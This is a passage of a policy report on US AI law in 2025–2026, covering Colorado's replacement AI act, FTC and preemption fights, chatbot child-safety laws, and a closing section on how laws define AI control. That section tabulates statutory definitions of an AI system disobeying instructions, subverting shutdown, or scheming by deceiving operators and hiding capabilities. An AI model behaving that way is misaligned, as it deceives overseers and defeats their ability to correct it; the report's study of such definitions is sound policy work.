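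The first claim has some judicial support. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that disparate-impact law might conflict with equal protection because it pressures employers to think about race. But in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in housing, while warning against numerical quotas. Whether the claim holds may depend on what the company changes. Removing a useless criterion for everyone does not treat people differently by race, but adding points to one race's scores does, and Congress has banned such adjustments in employment tests since 1991.

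The department's second claim, that the exemption covers "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'", overstates it. The act exempts only the use of AI to expand a pool, such as by advertising a job more widely, and does not mention choosing among the people in it. The department could still fairly ask why legislators needed the exemption if widening a pool harms nobody.

No judge ruled on either claim that spring. According to Cole, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, Weiser agreed not to enforce the act, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico approved the agreement, let the Justice Department join the suit and suspended the deadlines. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) dates the order to April 27 and calls it a temporary restraining order. Domenico based the order on Weiser's consent and did not find the act unconstitutional.

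The suit probably made legislators act faster, but it doesn't explain what they wrote, because the working group had proposed the main changes before xAI sued. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the pending suit could delay the new law as well.

### What went, what stayed and what widened

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

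| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer how to produce outputs | Any technology that computes scores, rankings or similar outputs from personal data, with exceptions |
| Role in the decision | Assists, and could alter the outcome | More than a minor factor, and affects the outcome |
| People protected | Colorado residents | Also nonresidents whom a business evaluates for opportunities in Colorado |
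| Fields | Eight | The same, without legal services |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; existing law applies |
| Risk programs and impact assessments | Required | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Public statements on managing discrimination risk | Required | None |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI | Required unless obvious | None |
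| Developer documentation | Uses, data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review; notice of important updates |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly, if possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, and how the AI contributed | Description of the decision and the tool's role, within 30 days; details of the tool and data on request |
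| Correction | Wrong personal data | Kept, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

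The new law removes nearly every duty to look for discrimination. It keeps most of the duties to inform people but weakens some of them. The old act required lenders to give the main reasons for refusing a loan, while the new law instead requires a description of the decision and the tool's part in it. Federal credit law still requires lenders to give reasons. Employers have no general federal duty to do so, so a rejected job applicant may learn that a program ranked her without learning why she ranked low.

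The old act required human review without defining it. The new law makes it easier for a company to refuse a review, because it can say that one would cost too much. If the company does offer a review, the reviewer must have training, access to the main evidence and the power to overrule the result, and may not simply "default to the system output".

The definition of the technology also widened, and can now include an old-fashioned scoring formula that nobody would call AI. Makers of general chatbots can easily avoid the law, though. It does not cover a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. A frontier developer can meet the second condition by adding one sentence to its policy. But if it sells a version of the model for screening job applicants, it has to supply the documentation.

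The original duties appear to have formally taken effect on June 30, 2026, because the repeal does not take effect until January 2027. Only Weiser could enforce them, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that he confirmed he would not do so that summer.

### Liability after the duty of care

The new law settles the dispute that caused the 2025 talks to fail. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their share of fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Holland & Knight (2026) called this a change "demanding immediate review of AI vendor contracts".

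These rules give companies a reason to keep some of the testing that the state no longer requires. An employer that can't pass its share of a judgment to the vendor will want to see test results before it buys, and a vendor will want to know how customers use its tool. Health-care companies have a reason too, because the law exempts many of them from its notice and documentation duties but not from its section on liability.

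The old act gave companies a reason to test, since complete records created a presumption in their favor. Under the new law, compliance is no defense to a discrimination claim, and executives worried about lawsuits may avoid commissioning studies that a plaintiff could later use in court. Large companies with in-house lawyers will probably keep testing and try to keep the results confidential, but small companies may stop testing.

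Weiser must take public comment, hold at least one hearing, and adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin. He may also clarify what "materially influence" means, which could determine whether a tool that sorts applications into three piles meets that standard. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for this work and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

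### The FTC objects to the new law as well

The FTC criticized Colorado's act even after the repeal. On July 1, 2026, it released the policy statement that Trump had ordered, for public comment. The order had set a 90-day deadline, which passed in March, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC (2026) reported that commissioners had approved the notice 2 to 0, and said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The commissioners knew about the repeal, since the proposal refers to the "recently revised" act in a passage reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

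The FTC based its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It argued that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate answer available, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal, such as "equity", deceives them. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that, in the FTC's view, a company might suppress a correct result to avoid disparate-impact liability in Colorado, and complying with the state's law would not excuse it. The company could protect itself by telling customers what its model aims for.

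That last point considerably weakens the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. Federal law usually displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. A vendor that reduces a gap between groups and tells employers it did so obeys Colorado's law without deceiving anyone. SB 26-189 also does not require anyone to alter outputs. The remaining pressure to do so comes from ordinary discrimination law, which applied to hiring and lending long before anyone used AI for them.

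The digital-rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that letting the commissioners judge which outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment, and that the FTC has no power to preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. EFF also warned that the proposal invited "jawboning", informal government pressure on companies, which Republicans had accused the Biden White House of using. The ACLU (2026) filed comments on the same day, July 31. Even a final policy statement would not bind courts, but a company that expects an FTC investigation may change its model anyway.

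### Virginia, Texas and Illinois chose differently

Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's original law in February 2025. It required reasonable care and impact assessments but covered a narrower range of systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24. He argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and that a rigid framework would burden small companies most.

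Texas started with a similar bill but enacted a very different law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation that the company fails to correct, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected. The intent requirement addresses Polis's complaint, but it also excludes nearly every case in which a model learns a discriminatory pattern that nobody intended.

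Illinois added a few sentences to its existing Human Rights Act. Since January 1, 2026, the Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected trait. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these purposes. The amendment does not require impact assessments or place separate duties on developers. But workers can use the Act's existing complaint process and remedies, whereas neither Colorado's old AI statute nor its new one gives them a right to sue.

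The Illinois approach has attracted much less political attention than Colorado's, although it expressly covers discriminatory effects. This may be partly because the amendment applies only to employers, does not require AI companies to report on their models, and does not create a state office to supervise algorithms.

### One hiring tool under four laws

Suppose a company with 500 employees uses a vendor's program to screen 1,000 applicants. The program passes 300 of the 600 applicants under 40 (50 percent) and 120 of the 400 who are 40 or older (30 percent), so the older group's rate is 0.6 times the younger group's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign for race and sex. They don't cover age, but the ratio is calculated the same way. The 20-point gap is more than six times its standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

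The vendor finds that the program deducts points from anyone who has spent over ten years in one job. Without that rule, it would pass 168 older applicants, or 42 percent, and the ratio would rise to 0.84. The younger group's results would not change, and the program would predict job performance just as well, so removing the rule would not make any output less truthful.

| Law | Is the gap enough for a violation? | What would bring it to light |
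|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Not by itself; the state would ask whether the impact was unlawful and whether the companies took reasonable care | The yearly impact assessment and review |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, but it can support a claim under existing discrimination law | A lawsuit, or testing by choice |
| Texas | No; the state must prove intent | An investigation by the attorney general |
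| Illinois | Possibly, because the law covers effects | A worker's complaint |

Under Colorado's original act, the employer should have found the gap in its yearly review. If it concluded that the program had discriminated unlawfully, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. The vendor would have had to warn its other customers, who were presumably rejecting older applicants for the same reason.

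The new act requires the employer to send explanations to all 580 rejected applicants within 30 days, but it does not require anyone to calculate the two pass rates. If the employer sends none and does not correct this in time, Colorado's consumer law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, or more than $11 million in theory if each missing explanation counts separately. A rejected 55-year-old who gets the explanation learns that a program helped reject her, but not that the program passes older people less often. If she sues under the state's discrimination law and wins $100,000, and the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the vendor, the vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000, regardless of their contract.

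In Texas, the employer is probably not liable under the AI law unless the state finds evidence that it meant to discriminate, such as an email recommending the ten-year rule to get a younger staff. In Illinois, the applicant can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and rely on the program's effect, although the employer may argue that the ten-year rule served a business need. State law matters more to her there than in some other places because the federal appeals court for Illinois ruled in 2019 that the federal age-discrimination law does not let outside applicants sue over disparate impact.

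## 2025 to 2026: the fight over overriding state laws, and child safety as the exception

The campaign against state AI laws went well beyond Colorado. From spring 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to use legislation, lawsuits and conditions on federal money to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026, they had not overridden any state AI law. Children were the one subject on which both parties still used the word "safety", and Republicans who wanted to override the states had to promise to leave child-safety laws alone.

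### "Patchwork" and "onerous"

States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a count that S&P Global cites. Critics call the result a patchwork, meaning that a company with customers nationwide must follow different rules in each state. Governor Polis, a Democrat, had made the same complaint about Colorado's act in 2024. President Trump used the word "patchwork" in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and wrote that 50 different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

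"Onerous" mattered more in practice, because a state with an onerous AI law could lose broadband money. Trump did not define the word, but he told the Commerce Department to list onerous laws that conflict with his policy of AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The list had to include, at least, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

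The second kind might include California's SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose information. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 is easier to defend because it requires plans and facts about matters like weapons risks and stolen model weights, which a company can provide without taking a position on a political controversy.

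According to S&P Global, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that state laws create a patchwork of different rules. If all developers follow New York's rules nationwide, they have only one set to learn, though people in the other 49 states had no vote on those rules.

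### The Senate strips out the moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions. It did not require Congress to replace those laws with federal rules. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors later asked the Senate to remove it.

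Senate budget rules limit what such a bill can contain, so Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new broadband money. He then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had worked for years on children's online safety. They cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name or likeness. But the exemption covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups feared that a company could use this phrase to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect.

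Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill to make online platforms take more care with minors. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. The opposition to the moratorium was smaller than that margin, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted with her once they had clearly lost.

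Republicans tried again in November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They planned to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

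### What the order could do, and what came of it

A president cannot override state law by executive order alone. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law, and so do regulations that Congress has authorized an agency to write. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen likewise told clients that state AI laws stayed enforceable unless a court or Congress acted (ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025)).

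Trump therefore told other officials to use the powers they had.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General: form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Task force created; the Justice Department backed xAI in suits against Colorado and Minnesota; no ruling against a state law |
| Commerce Department: list onerous state laws | March 11 | No sign of any effect on a state |
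| Commerce Department: deny leftover broadband money to states on the list | March 11 | Months of delay; no sign that a state lost money over an AI law |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | No such standard in force |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state laws on "truthful outputs" | March 11 | A proposal on July 1 |
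| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | A framework on March 20; no statute |

The task force's legal theories vary in strength. One is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. That makes it hard to argue that out-of-state production alone prevents a state from regulating a product. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would take a state to court over its AI law (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)). By then the Justice Department had joined the Colorado case, which xAI had started.

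Commerce's list seems to have mattered little. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the past year's main federal attempts to override state laws. It named the order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposal, but did not mention the list. The communications commission's deadline depended on the list, so any delay at Commerce would also have delayed the commission.

The broadband condition involved much more money. Congress had created a $42 billion program to extend internet service, and about $20 billion of it was still on hold in June, when the official in charge promised guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the agency offered to take applications to serve places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). At the end of that month, states were still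 waiting to learn how they could use all the money (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). When California accepted its funding in November, it disputed conditions that affected its rules on net neutrality and basic telephone service (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026).

Trump had limited power to set conditions on broadband grants. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must clearly state the conditions on grants to states, and that those conditions must relate to the program's purpose. The 2021 broadband law does not mention AI. Trump seems to have anticipated an objection on these grounds, since he told Commerce to withhold money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and to explain how fragmented state AI laws could harm broadband projects.

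The unclear threat deterred few state legislators. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states saw more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. In December, a technology trade association still described state regulation as expanding (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

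The order did not suspend any of the state duties already in force or due to start. California's companion-chatbot law took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 and California's provenance rules also took effect that year, as did Texas's ban on intentional discrimination by AI and Illinois's rules for employers. Colorado's duties ended because the state's own legislature repealed them.

### The exception for children gets narrower

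Trump's order told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "child safety protections", data centers or the state's own use of AI. This exemption appears only in section 8, on proposed legislation, so it is narrower than the carve-out of child safety from federal preemption efforts that ZwillGen described. It doesn't limit the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions. Morrison Foerster (2025) therefore warned that it was unclear whether California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots would end up on the list.

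The White House also said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Associated Press. But in August 2026 the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The ban protects adults as well as children, so the filing did not strictly break the promise. Still, it suggests that states cannot rely on the promise to cover every law that protects children.

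In its March proposals to Congress, the White House (2026) asked for parental controls, "commercially reasonable" age checks such as a parent's statement, and features to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But it also changed the exemption for state laws, which now covered "generally applicable laws protecting children, such as prohibitions on child sexual abuse material". A ban on such material is generally applicable because it covers anyone who has it, however it was made, while a law written only for chatbots is not. California's chatbot law was plainly safe under the December wording, but under the March wording a company could argue that Congress should override it as an undue burden.

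Laws like SB 53 would have fared worse. The White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and that they should not penalize developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. Blackburn, who had led the opposition to the moratorium, published a draft "Trump America AI Act" two days before the White House framework. According to Alston & Bird, her draft shared most of the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230.

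By June, the administration was offering to support KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and faces, if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Free-speech groups objected. The offer almost exactly met the condition Blackburn had set in 2025, when she opposed blocking state laws until Congress passed protections like KOSA.

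### What the chatbot laws require

Governor Newsom signed SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, on October 13, 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53. Parents had publicly blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and legislators passed the bill by 33 to 3 in the Senate and 59 to 1 in the Assembly. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs by responding like a human over many conversations, but not customer-service bots. The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he thought it could effectively ban minors from using such chatbots.

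The federal GUARD Act would go much further. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. The table compares the bill as introduced with SB 243 and SB 53.

| Subject | SB 243 (law) | GUARD Act (bill) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size | Providers of AI chatbots | Frontier developers, with most duties for the largest |
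| Telling users it is an AI | If a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors | At the start and every 30 minutes | None |
| Breaks | A reminder every three hours for known minors | None | None |
| Age checks | None | Every user | None |
| Ban for minors | None | AI companions | None |
| Self-harm | A published protocol, with referrals to crisis services | Criminal fines for chatbots that encourage suicide | None |
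| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to keep it from known minors | Criminal fines for chatbots that solicit minors | None |
| Catastrophic risk | None | None | A published framework and a report on each new model |
| Reports to government | Yearly, on crisis referrals, from July 2027 | None | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Enforcement | Suits by injured people, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher | Federal and state attorneys general, up to $100,000 per violation | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |

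The child-safety and frontier laws barely overlap. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she wants to kill herself, and the chatbot encourages her. If the company had no working protocol, her family could sue under SB 243. SB 53 would almost certainly not apply, because one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. Of the two laws, only SB 53 would be relevant if the same company's model gave expert help with a biological weapon to a terrorist. A company that develops both a frontier model and a companion chatbot has to comply with both laws, probably with different staff.

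One weakness of SB 243 is that several duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, and a company that doesn't ask users their age may never know. The GUARD Act would solve this by checking everyone's age, but then adults would have to identify themselves to use a chatbot, and the company would hold more sensitive data. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective remedies borrowed from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards (Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*).

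Many legislators chose stricter rules anyway. In June 2026, New York's legislature unanimously passed S 9051, which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026)). New York already required such chatbots to remind users that they were not talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts.

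Congress had more bills than agreement:

- John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).
- Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, also from different parties, proposed banning chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).
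- The House passed a package of child online safety measures by a large majority on June 29, but it differed from the Senate's versions (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)).
- A Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

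By late September, electricity costs were the only AI subject on which Congress could plausibly act before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Google was helping to write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions for some of its products, McQue reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

States could sometimes use existing laws instead of passing new ones. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*). If they win, a company that calls its product "safe" could face liability for that claim even in a state with no AI statute. Even the White House's March proposals would have preserved such suits, because consumer-protection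 law applies to every industry.

### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a national rule have a good argument that the cost of following 50 sets of definitions and deadlines is harder on small companies than on large ones, which can hire lawyers to do it. They also argue that a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, and that federal agencies know more about foreign adversaries and weapons than a state attorney general does.

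The states' defenders reply that Congress has been much more willing to propose removing state rules than writing federal ones. States can also try different approaches and copy what works. Illinois, for example, took the framework idea from California and New York and added an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies, according to the Associated Press. Supporting state action doesn't require opposing a federal law. In September 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general had asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development.

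The patchwork argument is weakest for frontier models, because few companies build them, most can afford lawyers, and New York copied most of its definitions from California. It is much stronger for chatbots, where Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills by August and legislators disagree about age checks, reminders and outright bans. Yet the White House wanted to override the frontier laws and exempt at least some of the child-safety laws. Compliance costs alone cannot explain that choice. The administration could argue that frontier models are a national security matter, but it also knew how the Senate had voted in 2025.

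### Does child safety protect the rest of safety law?

In 2025, supporters of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws offered to exempt child-safety laws, but Senator Blackburn and the groups she listened to did not trust the exemption, so the whole moratorium failed. The same month, California State Senator Wiener expanded SB 53 into a frontier safety bill. If the U.S. Senate had adopted even the five-year version of the moratorium, California would have risked losing federal money by enforcing the bill.

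The protection depended on opponents being unable to separate child safety from the rest of AI regulation. A carefully worded exemption for child safety could remove the main reason many Republicans had to vote no. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have required large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The pair's later FRONTIER Act kept protections for minors but would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects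 of the state frontier laws.

In polls, Americans seem to want AI rules that protect more than children. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. The question combined two popular goals, so it doesn't measure support for safety alone. That November, a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning group, found that 57 percent of respondents opposed blocking state AI laws and 19 percent supported it. The result might well have been different if the question had offered a strong federal law in exchange.

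To test whether attention to one kind of AI harm distracts people from others, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that these risks simply compete for public concern. But the experiments did not test child safety as a frame, and it is easier for a voter to worry about two problems at once than for a senator to get two concessions in one negotiation. A closer test would describe the same legal duty to some people as child protection and to others as AI safety.

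State votes also suggest that frontier safety bills can win support without being presented as child safety measures. Illinois legislators passed their frontier bill almost unanimously, with Republican votes, while Trump was threatening to punish states for such laws. Child safety seems most useful as a defense against broad preemption, and less necessary for passing a well-drafted frontier law.

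In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, after candidates from both parties campaigned on AI issues, including children's use of chatbots (WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026)). On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force. That would make a special exemption for children less important, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. For instance, a state might require incident reports within 15 days for many kinds of failure, while Congress required them within three days for only a few.

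## 2025 to 2026: alignment becomes "control" and "neutrality"

American politicians have repeatedly fought over "safety" and "bias" in legal texts, but drafters have seldom used the word "alignment". Congress included robustness and interpretability, but not alignment, in its list when it told NIST to define the aspects of trustworthy AI. The word does not appear in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's main directive on AI for the military and intelligence services. It appears once in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill largely about AI that escapes human control, where it refers to "alignment between identified risks and regulatory responses".

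The main reason is probably that a law requiring alignment would have to specify whose wishes a model must follow. Researchers can study how to make a model pursue a goal without settling who should choose it, but a court could hardly fine a company for a misaligned model until that was settled.

In technical documents, officials have replaced "alignment" with control, robustness and similar properties. In political argument, they treat the values a company trains into its model as a bias that the company should replace with neutrality. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic involved both kinds of language.

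### Control, steering and scheming

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness. It gave the lead to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Its reason was that the military can't rely on a system if nobody can predict what it will do. The plan defined none of the three terms and imposed no duties on companies. Alignment researchers already worked on all three subjects, so a laboratory could probably seek funding under the new heading without changing its experiments much.

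Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It directs national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each quality. The Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines two kinds of failure.

| Term | Definition | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (memorandum) | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Run set tasks and count the failures |
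| Robustness (memorandum) | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use | Repeat the tasks with unusual or hostile inputs |
| Steerability (memorandum) | People can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives | Change the objectives and see whether the behavior follows; the internal part is much harder to check |
| Controllability (memorandum) | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it | Cause a fault and time the correction |
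| Loss-of-control scenario (bill) | Any of seven faults, such as disobeying instructions, pursuing unintended goals or subverting a shutdown | Disobedience is easy to observe, but testers have to infer goals |
| Scheming behavior (bill) | The system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities | Compare its results when it has a reason to hide an ability and when it has none |

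Steerability comes closest to the narrow research sense of alignment, but the definition does not specify whose objectives count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the word as "steerable to the commander's intent". A perfectly steerable model would also serve a commander with unlawful aims, so the memorandum separately requires AI systems to operate within the law. The Council asks whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

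The memorandum sets no passing score for any of the four qualities. It gave agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods, some of them classified. Its most enforceable provision concerns vendors, because a lawyer can check a contract clause in minutes, while there is no agreed test for whether a model's "internal behavior" follows its objectives. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

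Privacy advocates at EPIC called the memorandum's promises to respect civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply to developers directly. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Releasing a model without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. This duty would be easy to enforce because it does not depend on the test results. A model that schemed in every test could still go on sale if its developer had taken part. Testers would mainly use the definitions to decide what to look for.

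Some definitions in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act are very broad. A chatbot that replies in English after a user's employer has told it to use French "behaves contrary to its instruction", which is enough to count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill also counts a "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets as an adverse AI incident, alongside scheming. But MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent machines, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for focusing on the failures most likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

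The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's approach of naming specific incidents. It lists a developer's loss of control over a model, and a model's deception of its developer, as critical safety incidents. Its entry for loss of control omits SB 53's condition that someone die or be injured.

### Trained values as political bias

Marc Andreessen complained in 2023 about people who wanted AI to reflect their own values, and Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" turned a similar complaint into a purchasing rule. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the rule to the military in an AI strategy memo.

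Hegseth targeted the phrase "responsible AI". In 2020, under Trump, the Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI, including "equitable", which called for steps to minimize unintended bias, and "governable", which called for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He told the department to avoid models whose ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers, and to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

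The memo thus treated a model's trained values and a company's contract terms as parts of the same problem, although they work differently. Training changes what a model tends to do, whereas a usage policy only lists what the customer has agreed not to do with the model, which may still comply if asked.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two restrictions

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout this time, the company's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

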